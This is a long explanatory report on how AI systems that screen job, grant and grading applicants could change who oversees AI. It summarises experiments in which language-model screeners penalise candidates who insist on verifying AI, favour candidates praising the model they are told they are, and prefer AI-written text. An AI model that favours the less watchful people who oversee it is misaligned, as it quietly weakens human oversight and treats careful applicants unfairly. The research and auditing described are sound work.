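# How AI used in hiring, admissions, promotion and grant review could change who oversees AI

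## How AI could influence who oversees it

Employers now use AI systems to sort job applications and conduct first interviews, and universities, journals and research funders have begun to try them on applications, manuscripts and grant proposals. Some of the people selected this way later check AI as part of their work, by approving AI software, auditing it, regulating it or grading what it writes. AI systems can therefore indirectly influence who oversees AI. Whether this weakens oversight is an open question, and researchers have evidence on several parts of it but very little on the whole.

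Suppose an insurance company is hiring a head of operational risk, whose job includes approving or refusing the AI tools that the claims department wants to buy. Four hundred people apply. The company uses an AI screener, which is an AI system that scores, ranks or filters candidates. This one uses a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can read, write and judge documents such as résumés. It ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads the top thirty applications. One applicant describes in her covering letter how she made her last employer recheck every automated refusal by hand for six months. Another, with the same qualifications, describes how he introduced a similar system ahead of schedule. If the screener ranks him twelfth and her fifty-first, the recruiter never reads about the rechecking, and the claims department may get a more lenient approver than it otherwise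 would have. The ranking could also be reversed, and finding out which way real screeners lean requires measurement.

Both applicants want to become overseers, people whose work includes checking, limiting or deciding on the use of AI. Managers, auditors, regulators, peer reviewers, board members and graders of AI output can all be overseers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more narrowly, as deliberate work by people whom an organisation has designated and trained for it. The paper divides this work into layers: correcting single outputs in real time, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-generated report on one patient; watching the system over many cases and redesigning or retraining it; and enforcing regulations and contracts. The insurer's head of risk acts before the tool arrives, and refusing a bad tool at that point stops it more completely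 than later corrections can.

Scrutiny is how readily and how well a person checks AI output and rejects it when it is wrong. A manager who rejects everything an AI produces scrutinises it poorly, because he also rejects its correct answers. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard is that an overseer steps in when the system makes errors and relies on it when it works well. So a sceptical sentence in a covering letter is a clue to the applicant's scrutiny but may be misleading.

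Oversight capacity is an institution's ability to catch and stop AI errors. It depends on the number of overseers and on their skill, willingness and authority. Hiring one lax overseer may not lower it much if a colleague in another layer of oversight catches what he misses. An observant overseer who has no power to act adds little. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of control.

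A selection effect is a change in the make-up of a group that comes from who enters, rises or leaves, while the individuals stay as they were. Take 200 equally qualified applicants, of whom 100 would catch a certain flaw in an AI tool and 100 would miss it. A screener passes 30 of those who would catch it and 40 of those who would miss it. People who would catch the flaw made up 50% of the pool and make up 43% of the shortlist, though nobody has learned or forgotten anything. In general, if *s* is an applicant's scrutiny and *w* the applicant's chance of selection, then on average

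mean *s* of those selected − mean *s* of the pool = Cov(*w*, *s*) / mean *w*

With *s* equal to 1 for people who catch the flaw and 0 for the rest, the covariance in the example is −0.025 and the mean chance is 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives the drop of seven percentage points. (Biologists know this identity as the selection term of the Price equation.) Scrutiny shifts only if the covariance is not zero. A screener that doesn't measure scrutiny will still shift it by rewarding a correlated trait, such as a way of writing. A screener can also be crude or unfair in many other respects without changing scrutiny.

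### Selection, persuasion, deskilling and replacement

Oversight can also weaken through persuasion, deskilling and replacement, whoever got the job. In persuasion, people change their minds. For example, a head of risk might use an AI assistant every day for a year, find it reliable and stop asking for evidence. In deskilling, people lose an ability or never acquire it. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) describes this worry in law firms, where junior associates have learned their trade on routine work that AI can now do. Unless the firms find another way to train them, they may end up with lawyers who supervise AI without the judgement to know when it is wrong. In replacement, the company abolishes the overseer's post and lets one piece of software approve another.

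The insurer could tell these apart with a yearly test. It would slip known errors into the AI output that its overseers check and count how many each person finds. Under persuasion or deskilling, the same people find fewer errors than they did the year before. Under selection, each person's score stays the same, but the average falls as new people arrive. Under replacement, scores may stay the same, but fewer people take the test. The remedies also differ, since training may restore a lost skill but doesn't reach people the insurer never hired.

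These routes can reinforce each other. Research by Rosanna Bellini, Emily Black and Sajel Surati, summarised in NYU's *Hiring Is Now AI Vs. AI*, found that AI in recruitment brought only marginal gains in efficiency while weakening recruiters' skills and meaningful human oversight. A recruiter who has lost the habit of reading applications closely is poorly placed to notice that the AI screener is biased.

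### The five links

For selection by AI to weaken the oversight of AI, five things must hold together.

1. AI takes part in choosing people for posts that include oversight of AI.
2. Its choices correlate with scrutiny, so that people who check less get through a little more often.
3. Human reviewers do not correct the lean, and neither does the market, for instance through rival employers who hire the people the screener passed over.
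4. The effect persists from one round of selection to the next, or grows.
5. The changed staff catches fewer AI errors.

If any of these conditions is entirely false, the worry is unfounded. More likely each is partly true, and the overall effect shrinks with each one. Suppose a screener's bias would cut the share of careful checkers by seven points, as in the example above, but recruiters undo half of that and only a third of the institution's overseers were hired through such a screener. The share among all overseers then falls by a little over one point, which few institutions would notice. Repetition over many rounds increases the effect, by an amount that depends on how quickly staff turn over and whether the people already inside influence the next selection.

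The type of evidence varies from link to link. Some comes from field experiments with real applicants, and some from simulations in which LLMs play the people. For example, *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a simulation to model a loop that runs from résumé screening to company boards.

No step in this process requires an AI system to have goals of its own. The insurer's screener might mark down the woman who rechecked the refusals because the texts it was trained on describe automation as progress, or because the company advertised for someone who would speed up adoption. The recruiter stops after thirty applicants because the afternoon is over. Other insurers may use a similar model and pass over the same woman. The man who gets the job later writes the advertisement for his deputy and asks for the qualities he values in himself. Everyone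 involved has an ordinary motive, and the covariance in the formula doesn't depend on motive. Some AI researchers describe a wider process of this sort, called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their institutions through many small handovers rather than a seizure of power.

An AI screener can be biased without any hostile plan, so an inspector who searched its reasoning for one could miss the bias. A more promising method is to give the screener many pairs of applicants who match in everything except how they talk about checking AI, and compare how many from each group get through.

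### What AI does in selection today

AI can play three roles in a selection, and surveys of "AI use" often don't distinguish between them. It can rank applications, which determines which ones a person reads. It can advise the person making the decision by providing a score, a summary or a recommendation. Or it can decide, admitting or rejecting applicants with no human involved.

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of employers have adopted some form of AI-assisted hiring, a figure taken from publications of 2021 and 2024. The 2021 publication predates ChatGPT, so the figure is a poor guide to the spread of LLMs, and "some form" could mean anything from a keyword filter to an automated interview.

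*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at a firm that received 70,884 applications. They randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI took part in tens of thousands of selections by asking the interview questions, but human recruiters evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire. Applicants in the AI group received more offers, started work more often and were more likely to stay through the initial period of the job.

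Aka and colleagues studied an arrangement in which the AI also gives marks. They ran two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviewer talks with each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes (two of the four authors have positions there). The interview produces a report with a rating for each skill on a four-point scale, a total score out of 100, a proctoring score meant to flag cheating, and a link to the video and transcript. In the larger experiment the platform advertised a single job, junior front-end engineer, and received applications from 34,493 people, of whom 25,536 went onto the AI track. What happened to them there is worth following in numbers:

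| Stage on the AI track | People |
| --- | --- |
| Invited to the AI interview | 25,536 |
| Completed it | 6,403 |
| Received the platform's "pass" label | 287 |
| Shortlisted by a recruiter | 35 |

A hiring manager who had not seen the AI reports then interviewed the shortlist and made the pass-or-fail decision. Formally, the AI only advised, since recruiters could see and shortlist any of the 25,536 applicants. But they did not consider people who had skipped the interview, and they concentrated on those with the label, about 1% of the track. Aka and colleagues regard such shortcuts as unavoidable when one recruiter receives thousands of applications. In their smaller experiment, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates, few enough to read each application in detail. The influence of an AI's advice seems to depend a good deal on how many applications the recruiter has to review.

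AI can also influence hiring before anyone applies. Bellini, Black and Surati call it an "invisible architect" of recruitment because it shapes how employers define jobs as well as how they evaluate candidates. If an AI drafts the job description for a head of risk, it has influenced the selection even if a person then reads every application.

There is no good count of how many promotions involve AI. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools used in promotion as well as hiring, and Mao and colleagues cite research on using LLMs to evaluate employees' performance, but neither gives a figure. The New York law requires employers to have these tools audited for bias, but *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that the audits measure unequal outcomes only by race and gender. A tool that gave lower scores to everyone who insisted on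 checking AI could therefore pass the audit.

The 90% figure covers employers and can't be applied to universities, journals or funders, where other people make the rules and the three roles take other forms. Software ranks applicants when an admissions office lets it set the order in which staff read applications. A chatbot advises when a peer reviewer pastes a manuscript into it and adopts its criticisms, perhaps without the editor's knowledge. A model decides the outcome of at least some proposals when a funder uses it to discard the weakest third before the panel meets. These selections affect oversight more slowly than hiring does, by influencing who trains in a field, whose criticism of AI systems is published, and who later has the standing to sit on a board or advise a regulator.

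### AI interviews of the people who grade AI

AI screening affects AI oversight most directly at companies that recruit experts to train and grade AI models. A grader reads a model's output, such as a legal brief, and marks it against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares the task to editing, which involves judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured. Developers use these marks to evaluate and train models, so a grader who misses a confidently stated error may also help train the model to make similar ones.

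Mercor, a San Francisco company, does this on a large scale. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and was then paying its experts about $2 million a day (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). By August 2026 it was paying them more than $4 million a day (The Star, 2026, *The work of helping AI destroy work*). On its careers page, Mercor claims all of the top five AI laboratories as customers and describes its product as models that predict how well someone will do a job "better than a human can". Its chief executive announced in November that the same network of experts now serves ordinary companies that want to evaluate their own AI agents (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

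An AI first interviews people who apply for this work. Mercor's *AI Interview*, the company's guide for applicants, describes a conversation of about 20 minutes in which the AI asks role-specific questions, produces a transcript and evaluates the performance. The guide calls this the "standard and only method for screening candidates" and offers no human alternative. Applicants may retake an interview up to three times. The result then carries over to every later application that requires the same interview, so one AI judgement can affect a person's applications for many grading jobs. Angelo reports that Mercor's staff review the interviews afterwards, and Mercor tells applicants that their applications stay under review until a hiring team has finished.

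The process at micro1 is similar and somewhat better described. According to micro1's *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts*, the AI interviewer questions an applicant on three to five skills for five to seven minutes each. The applicant then does an exercise that resembles real grading work, which software scores. Human recruiters then receive a report on the interview and the exercise. micro1 also operates on a large scale. Its *Hire deeply vetted subject-matter experts to train AI models with human data* reports 250,000 candidates screened a month and more than 1,000 AI trainers hired. In one later month, micro1 needed over 1,400 experts.

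Accounts differ on how closely people check the AI's conclusions. micro1's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) by Design* states that AI scores are only advisory and that someone reviews all transcripts and recordings before a candidate advances or drops out. Aka and colleagues, writing about the same platform, note that recruiters typically do not use the link to the video and transcript. The two accounts may describe different clients or periods, and the experiments concerned junior technical jobs, not graders. Still, the second account is more plausible given the number of screenings. If each of 250,000 monthly screenings produced a transcript and a reviewer spent five minutes on it, the reading would take nearly 21,000 hours a month, or about 130 people working full time. If only a quarter of candidates finish the interview, as in the larger experiment, it would still take more than thirty people,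 not counting time spent watching recordings.

Little about the scoring is public. Mercor's guide gives no criteria, and the company does not release recordings or transcripts to applicants, so rejected experts cannot find out which answer counted against them. micro1's *Who is Zara?*, a page about its AI recruiter, refers to "predefined criteria" without listing them, and Aka and colleagues could not examine the prompts because they are proprietary. The bias checklist that micro1 gives its human reviewers includes race, gender, language and disability, but not attitudes to AI. The companies' accounts do not show whether an applicant would gain or lose by telling the interviewer that she would look up every citation a model gave her.

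There are decent reasons to expect her to gain. Laboratories pay for graders who find errors, and a supplier whose graders miss them should eventually lose business. Mercor forbids applicants to use LLMs to compose their answers or to rate model responses, which suggests that it wants independent judgement. AI interviews can also identify people who lack the skills to check an AI's work. In the larger experiment by Aka and colleagues, about 21% of those who finished the interview had listed at least one required skill on their résumé but showed no proficiency in it. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96.1% of the skill ratings. Someone who does not know JavaScript will not catch an AI's mistakes in it, whatever their attitude to AI, so this kind of screening could raise oversight capacity even if it slightly favoured AI enthusiasts.

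Much then depends on how automatically scored exercises like micro1's award points. The company does not specify whether applicants earn points for finding planted errors or for matching an existing set of marks. The first method would select for scrutiny. The second would select people who grade as earlier graders did, or as a model did if a model wrote the answer key.

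## How AI screeners treat candidates who insist on checking AI

Recruitment companies keep their scoring criteria private, but researchers can test the kind of language model that does the scoring. Mao and colleagues gave seven models pairs of job applications that differed in AI-trust stance, the attitude to AI that a candidate expresses. All seven showed a sceptic penalty, a disadvantage for candidates who stress verification and human control of AI. The penalty was large when both applications came from the same résumé and differed only in stance, and much smaller when they came from different people.

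The researchers started from a public collection of 2,484 real résumés in 24 job categories. They kept those with an introductory paragraph of 50 to 500 words that contained no reference to AI, which left 566. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then rewrote each introduction to fit four kinds of candidate:

- a trusting candidate, who is confident that AI is reliable and wants to automate more work
- a sceptical candidate, who knows AI well but insists on manual verification and wants people to keep the power to decide
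- a neutral candidate, who uses AI for tasks such as drafting and analysis, keeps its output traceable and reviews it as a matter of routine
- a candidate who does not mention AI and stresses communication, planning and reliability

GPT-4o had instructions to change as little as possible, ideally by adding a sentence or a couple of clauses. It had to keep every skill and achievement, invent no credentials and stay within 20% of the original length. For example, it might add a remark about checking automated reports by hand to an accountant's introduction and change nothing else.

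The seven models then acted as screeners. Each received two introductions and the name of a job, and had to answer A or B. It did not see the rest of the résumé. Models often favour whichever candidate comes first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the model's probability of choosing each version. They called the result a tie if the two averages differed by less than 0.002. They then calculated a signed preference score:

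score = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

When GPT-4o acted as the screener, it favoured trusting over sceptical candidates by 80.74 points. The paper's score is wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, with ties counted as zero, so the trusting version had 457 more wins than losses in 566 comparisons. If there was one tie, the trusting version won 511 times and the sceptical version 54 times.

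The score measures how often a model favors one version, not how strongly. Average probabilities of 51% and 49% count as a full win, so a model with a slight but consistent preference could score close to 100. Where a model's probabilities were unavailable, the researchers used only its choices, and a version had to be chosen in both orders to count as the winner. Because of this difference, scores are only roughly comparable between models.

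### Two versions of the same candidate

| Screener | Trusting over sceptical | Neutral over sceptical | No mention over sceptical | Trusting over neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.70 | 46.46 | 9.36 | 15.20 |
| GPT-4o | 80.74 | 79.16 | 12.90 | 36.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.60 | 61.70 | 54.24 | 5.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.66 | 81.44 | 58.30 | −34.46 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.04 | 16.08 | 6.18 | 2.82 |
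| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.22 | 72.44 | 61.84 | −2.42 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.74 | 72.08 | 21.22 | 15.90 |

With every model, the sceptical version lost to each alternative more often than it won. With 566 comparisons and few ties, chance could produce a score of up to about eight points in either direction. Of the 21 scores against the sceptic, only Claude 3 Haiku's 6.18 is within that range.

Mao and colleagues required the same professional tone in all versions, so the sceptical applicants did not rant about AI, which might have been a reasonable ground for rejection. The sceptics argued for verification, accountability and human oversight, habits many employers would want in someone who works with unreliable software. The screeners often explained their choices by describing the other candidate as more "efficient" or "strategic", or better suited to modern ways of working. They treated the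 language of oversight as less relevant than generic professional strengths. These explanations agree with the scores, though a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its choice.

Comparing sceptics with candidates who do not mention AI ("silent" candidates) shows that the penalty has different sources in different models. GPT-4o gave a great deal of credit for mentioning AI, favouring both trusting and neutral candidates over silent ones by about 81 points. It gave sceptics no such credit and placed them slightly behind silent candidates. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed sceptics far behind silent candidates. If the insurer in the earlier example used either of these two models, the applicant who rechecked every automated refusal would have done better to leave that out of her letter.

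The models did not consistently favour trusting candidates. Gemini 3 Flash favoured neutral candidates over trusting ones by about 34 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the same by 2.42 points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Mao and colleagues suggest that some models treated the neutral version as the stronger or more strategic one. Gemini 3 Flash ranked neutral candidates first, followed by trusting, silent and sceptical ones.

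This order complicates the worry about oversight because the neutral candidate also reviews AI output. Someone who does so routinely may catch as many errors as someone who calls human oversight "non-negotiable", the phrase used to describe the sceptic to GPT-4o. A screener that prefers neutral candidates to sceptics might therefore leave scrutiny unchanged. A preference for trusting candidates over sceptics is more worrying, since the trusting candidate was meant to regard human judgement as "often inconsistent, slow, or biased". The experiment measured how models respond to stated attitudes but did not test how well people with those attitudes find mistakes.

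### Different candidates for the same job

Employers rarely choose between two versions of the same person, so Mao and colleagues ran a second test with pairs of real candidates from the same job category. With two accountants, for example, the first received the trusting introduction and the second the sceptical one, and the model chose between them. The researchers then swapped the introductions and asked the model to choose again. If the same accountant won clearly both times, the attitude to AI had made no difference and the comparison counted as a tie.

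The gap between trusting and sceptical candidates shrank to between 0.54 and 19.36 points. GPT-4o's fell from 80.74 to 5.74, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 45.22 to 0.54. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest models tested, had the largest remaining gap, and the other four had gaps of 2.68 to 7.16. The sceptic still came out behind in all 21 comparisons, sometimes by less than a point. Mao and colleagues conclude that differences in experience, qualifications and fit decide most contests, and that stance alone would not broadly determine who gets hired. The screeners read only the candidates' introductions, so a complete résumé would probably weaken the effect further.

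Even if "qualifications dominate", a gap of a few points can visibly change the shortlist when only a few applicants get through. For a rough estimate, suppose that a screener's ratings of applicants follow a bell curve, and that a trusting introduction adds a fixed bonus. Stance then decides the outcome only between people whose ratings would otherwise differ by less than the bonus. With GPT-4o this happens in 5.74% of pairs, which implies a bonus of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of the insurer's 400 applicants are trusting and half sceptical, and the recruiter reads the top 30, an average of 16 or 17 of those 30 would be trusting. With Claude 3 Haiku's gap, about 20 would be trusting, and with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, the split would be almost even.

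The format of the test also affects the result. Mao and colleagues used paired comparisons because models that rated résumés one at a time gave nearly all of them high marks. Some real screeners, such as micro1's interviewer, do score candidates separately, and a penalty that decides a forced choice might barely change a score out of 100. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, shows how much such details can matter. It tested five models on 40,726 requests in which applications differed only in the applicant's name. It followed up an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, in which the same models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

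The models in this audit declared a tie in every comparison between applications with identical content, whether the varying detail was race or a hobby. They also favoured first-listed candidates, an effect as large as any demographic effect in the study, and nearly always recognised a transparent audit. Mao and colleagues corrected for order, but their screeners could not declare a tie. Two almost identical introductions with opposite remarks about AI also look a lot like a test. But unlike a name, a remark about how someone works is relevant to a job, so the models might not have declared these pairs ties even if they could.

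### Possible reasons for the penalty

An AI screener that prefers candidates who mention using AI may be making a sensible guess about their skills, much as human recruiters do. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed 1,725 people with hiring experience pairs of fictitious CVs for office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an interview invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Recruiters who often used AI themselves rewarded these skills more. Those hiring graphic designers worried more about AI's harm to creative work and rewarded the skills less.

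This explains the credit for mentioning AI better than it explains the penalty for scepticism. GPT-4o's instructions described the sceptic as knowledgeable about AI and the silent candidate as unfamiliar with it. If the screeners were rewarding knowledge, the sceptic should have beaten the silent candidate, but she never did. A screener could instead be predicting that a sceptic will work more slowly because she checks everything, which may be correct in some jobs. Mao and colleagues accept that enthusiasm for AI can indicate adaptability, and describe their results as a preference that may be unfair in some settings and reasonable in others.

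The results for chefs and fitness workers count against the skills explanation. An employer can learn almost nothing about a chef's cooking from the chef's view of AI. If GPT-4o's preferences had come from inferences about what each job required, they should have been concentrated in jobs that use a lot of AI. Instead, they ran in broadly the same direction across the 24 categories, including these two. The categories averaged only about 24 résumés each, and the researchers published this breakdown only for GPT-4o, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than of the size of the penalty in any one trade.

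The jobs that matter more for AI oversight are those in which insisting on verification is a qualification. The screeners saw only a job title, not a description of the duties, so they had no indication that the successful candidate would have to check AI. A model that marks down a sceptical chef might favour a sceptical head of risk if the advertisement asked for someone to challenge suppliers' claims. Rerunning the experiment with such advertisements would take few resources and would provide better evidence about oversight than any of the existing results.

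Tone is another plausible cause, because AI graders can lower a candidate's marks for style alone. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models mark job-interview answers on a five-point scale. Each answer had a confident version and a version with the same content but hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower. The sceptics in the hiring experiment did not hedge, however. Their description, like that of the trusting candidates, called for someone "polite but firm".

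The sceptic differs in saying something unfavourable, even if politely, and models may reward affirmation more generally. They may also reward action. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in AI judges, describes an "action bias", a tendency to prefer detailed, actionable steps to a safer and more cautious response. That definition concerns answers to questions, and applying it to job applicants is a guess. Mao and colleagues' control, the candidate who never mentions AI, can't show whether models penalise caution in general or only caution about AI. It would help to add candidates who insist just as firmly on checking something else, such as suppliers' invoices or a colleague's spreadsheets. If they lost as often as the AI sceptics, the penalty would have little to do with AI, though it would still disadvantage people who like to check things.

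The experiment also used GPT-4o to write every version. Models can favour text written by particular AI models, and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that they do so independently of candidate quality. A preference for GPT-4o's prose can't by itself explain the penalty, since GPT-4o wrote the sceptical introductions too and models from three other companies also marked them down. But GPT-4o may write enthusiasm better than doubt. Adding a sentence on human oversight to a sales manager's introduction might make the paragraph awkward, and any competent reader would then prefer the smoother version. GPT-4o reported whether each rewrite fitted its stance, which does not test whether the four versions were equally well written. All seven screeners read the same texts, so their agreement would not reveal such a flaw. Having people write new versions,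 or rate the existing ones for quality without knowing the purpose, would largely settle whether writing quality explains the penalty.

Finally, a model might favour people who praise AI because its instructions describe it as an AI. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found such an effect in hiring. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a candidate for marketing manager whose profile complimented one AI model and dismissed another. When they told GPT-4o in its instructions that it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.167 on a seven-point scale and the one who praised Gemini 4.983. When they told it that it was Gemini, the candidate who praised GPT averaged 5.046 and the one who praised Gemini 5.115. In all eight tests with job candidates, the ratings favoured whoever praised the model named in the instructions.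 The differences were below 0.2 points, but the pattern was statistically clear because the ratings varied so little between runs.

Loyalty to a named product may not extend to AI as a whole, and a check by Mao and colleagues suggests that a screener's identity as an AI contributes little to the penalty for sceptical candidates. They normally told the model that it was an AI-powered résumé screener, but in one variant they told it to take on the identity of a human expert in recruitment. With this change, GPT-4o's preference for trusting over sceptical candidates fell only slightly, from 80.74 to 78.62. With Gemini 3 Flash, the same preference fell from 55.66 to 46.46, but the preference for neutral over sceptical candidates rose slightly. A model may keep its usual associations while playing a human, so the check does not entirely rule out identity as a cause.

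Tone and uneven writing are the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because the experiment did not control for either. Skill can explain part of the preference for candidates who use AI, and identity can explain very little of the penalty.

### Do models favour AI in general?

Some of the penalty could come from a broader tendency to rate anything connected with AI highly. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) looked for this tendency in 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They first asked each model for five ranked recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists. When it appeared, its average rank was 1.23, so it usually came first. It was in nearly every list about studies and start-ups, 61% of those about careers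 and 41% of those about investments.

Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists. Models were also asked for the best or most promising options at present, and that wording itself makes them recommend AI more often. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore call this result "prominence" and use "bias" only for tests with a known answer.

The researchers ran such a test on salaries, using US government records of jobs offered to foreign workers on H-1B visas. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 others in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated the pay of AI jobs by 11.03% on average and that of the other jobs by 3.51%. The researchers then swapped the job titles in 495 matched pairs, leaving the occupation, location and all other details unchanged. An AI title alone raised the predicted salary by 10.17%. In the records for those pairs, the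 AI jobs paid only 2.66% more, so the models had exaggerated a real premium.

The third test checked whether a general bias towards high technology could explain this result. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes had awarded. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were about 28% higher for AI programmes than for comparable programmes in neighbouring computing subjects. All 11 models erred in AI's favour on both salaries and credentials.

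This is indirect evidence about the sceptic penalty. Trabelsi and colleagues measured how models value AI as a field, and no candidate in their tests expressed an opinion about it. An applicant who has spent five years auditing AI systems mentions AI throughout her résumé and is also a professional sceptic. The salary result suggests that a model might overrate her, and the hiring experiment suggests that it might mark her down, but neither shows which effect would be larger. The salary test is more closely related to the credit that screeners gave for mentioning AI than to their treatment of people who doubt it.

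Evidence on models' opinions about AI in recruitment is somewhat closer to the hiring experiment. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether AI-assisted hiring is better than human-only hiring at identifying top candidates. It also tested the reverse claim, and presented both claims in 12 languages. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour AI-assisted hiring, the models' average scores ranged from 0.29 to 1.04. Every model rejected the claim for human-only hiring more strongly than it endorsed the claim for AI-assisted hiring. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 1.00 for the rejection and 0.07 for the endorsement.

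That asymmetry resembles the pattern in the hiring experiment, where models consistently marked down scepticism but only sometimes rewarded trust. But it also appeared on unrelated topics. For example, the same models rejected the claim that men are more effective managers much more strongly than they endorsed the claim that women are. Part of the apparent bias towards AI may therefore be a broader tendency to reject unfavourable comparisons of many kinds, which again suggests that tone plays a role. The models may also be right about AI-assisted hiring, given how well the AI interviews did in Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment.

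There is also evidence that models do not simply prefer AI. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo and Mok (2026) asked eight models how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with various tasks. The models rated the human expert higher, as people tend to do. But when they saw examples of how each had performed and had to choose one, their choices did not match those ratings. A model's preference between people and machines seems to depend on how the question is asked, and résumé screeners are never asked it directly.

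Trabelsi and colleagues suggest three causes of the tendency they measured, but they tested none of them. First, public writing associates AI with growth and innovation, and models learn the association from it. Second, developers tell the models that they are AI assistants and train them to give answers that people like, which are often ambitious or agreeable. Third, later models learn from text that earlier models wrote, which may strengthen the association. The first cause would also explain why "efficient" and "strategic" came up so often in the screeners' reasons.

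### Newer models, promotions and performance reviews

Newer models have superseded all seven screeners in the hiring experiment, and nobody appears to have repeated it on later models. Mao and colleagues also ran the seven without the step-by-step reasoning that many models can do before they answer. Audits of AI hiring continue, but they usually examine characteristics other than whether a candidate insists on checking AI. *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), for example, tests how screeners respond to applicants' qualifications and names.

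Whether the old results still apply is partly a question of trend. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that bias in AI grows stronger from one generation of models to the next. The hiring experiment allows a small check, since it included an older and a newer model from both Google and Anthropic:

| Score for neutral over sceptical | Same résumé | Different candidates |
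| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.70 | 5.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.44 | 3.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.08 | 17.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72.44 | 5.02 |

In both pairs of models, the newer one penalised the sceptic more consistently when everything else was equal, and less when the candidates were different people. The scores for trusting and for silent candidates moved in the same directions. This may be because more capable models are better at recognising real differences in qualifications, and consider attitude only when there are none. If that continues, current models would use scepticism mainly as a tie-breaker. But the pattern comes from two pairs of models, and the two Claude models differ in size as well as age, so the hypothesis still needs testing on today's screeners.

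More recently, Trabelsi and colleagues found that models released in the middle of 2026 still tended to overrate AI. This makes it less likely that the credit for mentioning AI has vanished, but it is not evidence either way about whether the sceptic penalty persists.

Promotions are even less studied, although they matter for oversight because senior staff approve AI systems and supervise the people who check them. Chatbots can now write complete performance reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks*. Lauren Hicks, an employment lawyer quoted there, points out that reviews influence promotions, bonuses and redundancies, so any bias in a review carries over into those decisions. If an employee has delayed two AI projects by asking for more testing, a model writing her review could describe her as thorough or as resistant to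 change. No experiment seems to have tested which description is more likely.

The closest research concerns leniency. Human supervisors rarely use the lowest ratings and tend to cluster their ratings around the middle of the scale. Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka investigated whether LLMs do the same when evaluating employees. According to the IZA@LISER Network's summary, *AI as the evaluator* (2026), the models were also too generous in subjective reviews but did considerably better than people when they had objective data. An overseer's work can supply such data, for example the number of planted errors she found in a year. Including this number in her review gives a model firmer evidence than her attitude, which leaves less room for a sceptic penalty than a review based on a manager's general impressions.

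## The advantage of AI-written applications

Even if the applicant who rechecked every automated refusal left that out of her letter, the AI screener might still rank her lower because she wrote the letter herself. In several experiments, language models have preferred text written by language models to text written by people. A screener with this preference favours applicants who let AI write for them, whatever those applicants think of AI. This changes oversight only if they check AI output better or worse than other applicants do, and there is much less evidence about that than about the preference.

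Researchers usually discuss this advantage as self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above comparable text by people or other models. Applicants who write without AI are at a disadvantage if screeners rate AI text above human text. Whether a screener rates its own text above another model's matters only to applicants choosing between AI tools.

### Résumé summaries by people and by models

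The main experiment on hiring comes from Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They began with 2,484 résumés that job seekers had written before LLMs came into wide use, apparently the same public collection that Mao and colleagues used for the sceptic penalty. After cleaning, 2,245 résumés with a usable opening summary remained. The researchers removed each summary, gave the rest of the résumé to a model and asked it to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. They then gave the same model both summaries, in random order, and had it choose the stronger candidate without the rest of the résumé or the name of a job.

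Self-preference, measured like the sceptic penalty as wins minus losses, ranged from 26 to 98 points in all nine models except the smallest, Llama 3.2-1B.

A model may simply write better summaries than most job seekers, so Xu and colleagues tried to control for quality in two ways. They first fitted a regression to the pairs that took account of length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. If β is the remaining effect of the screener having written the text, then

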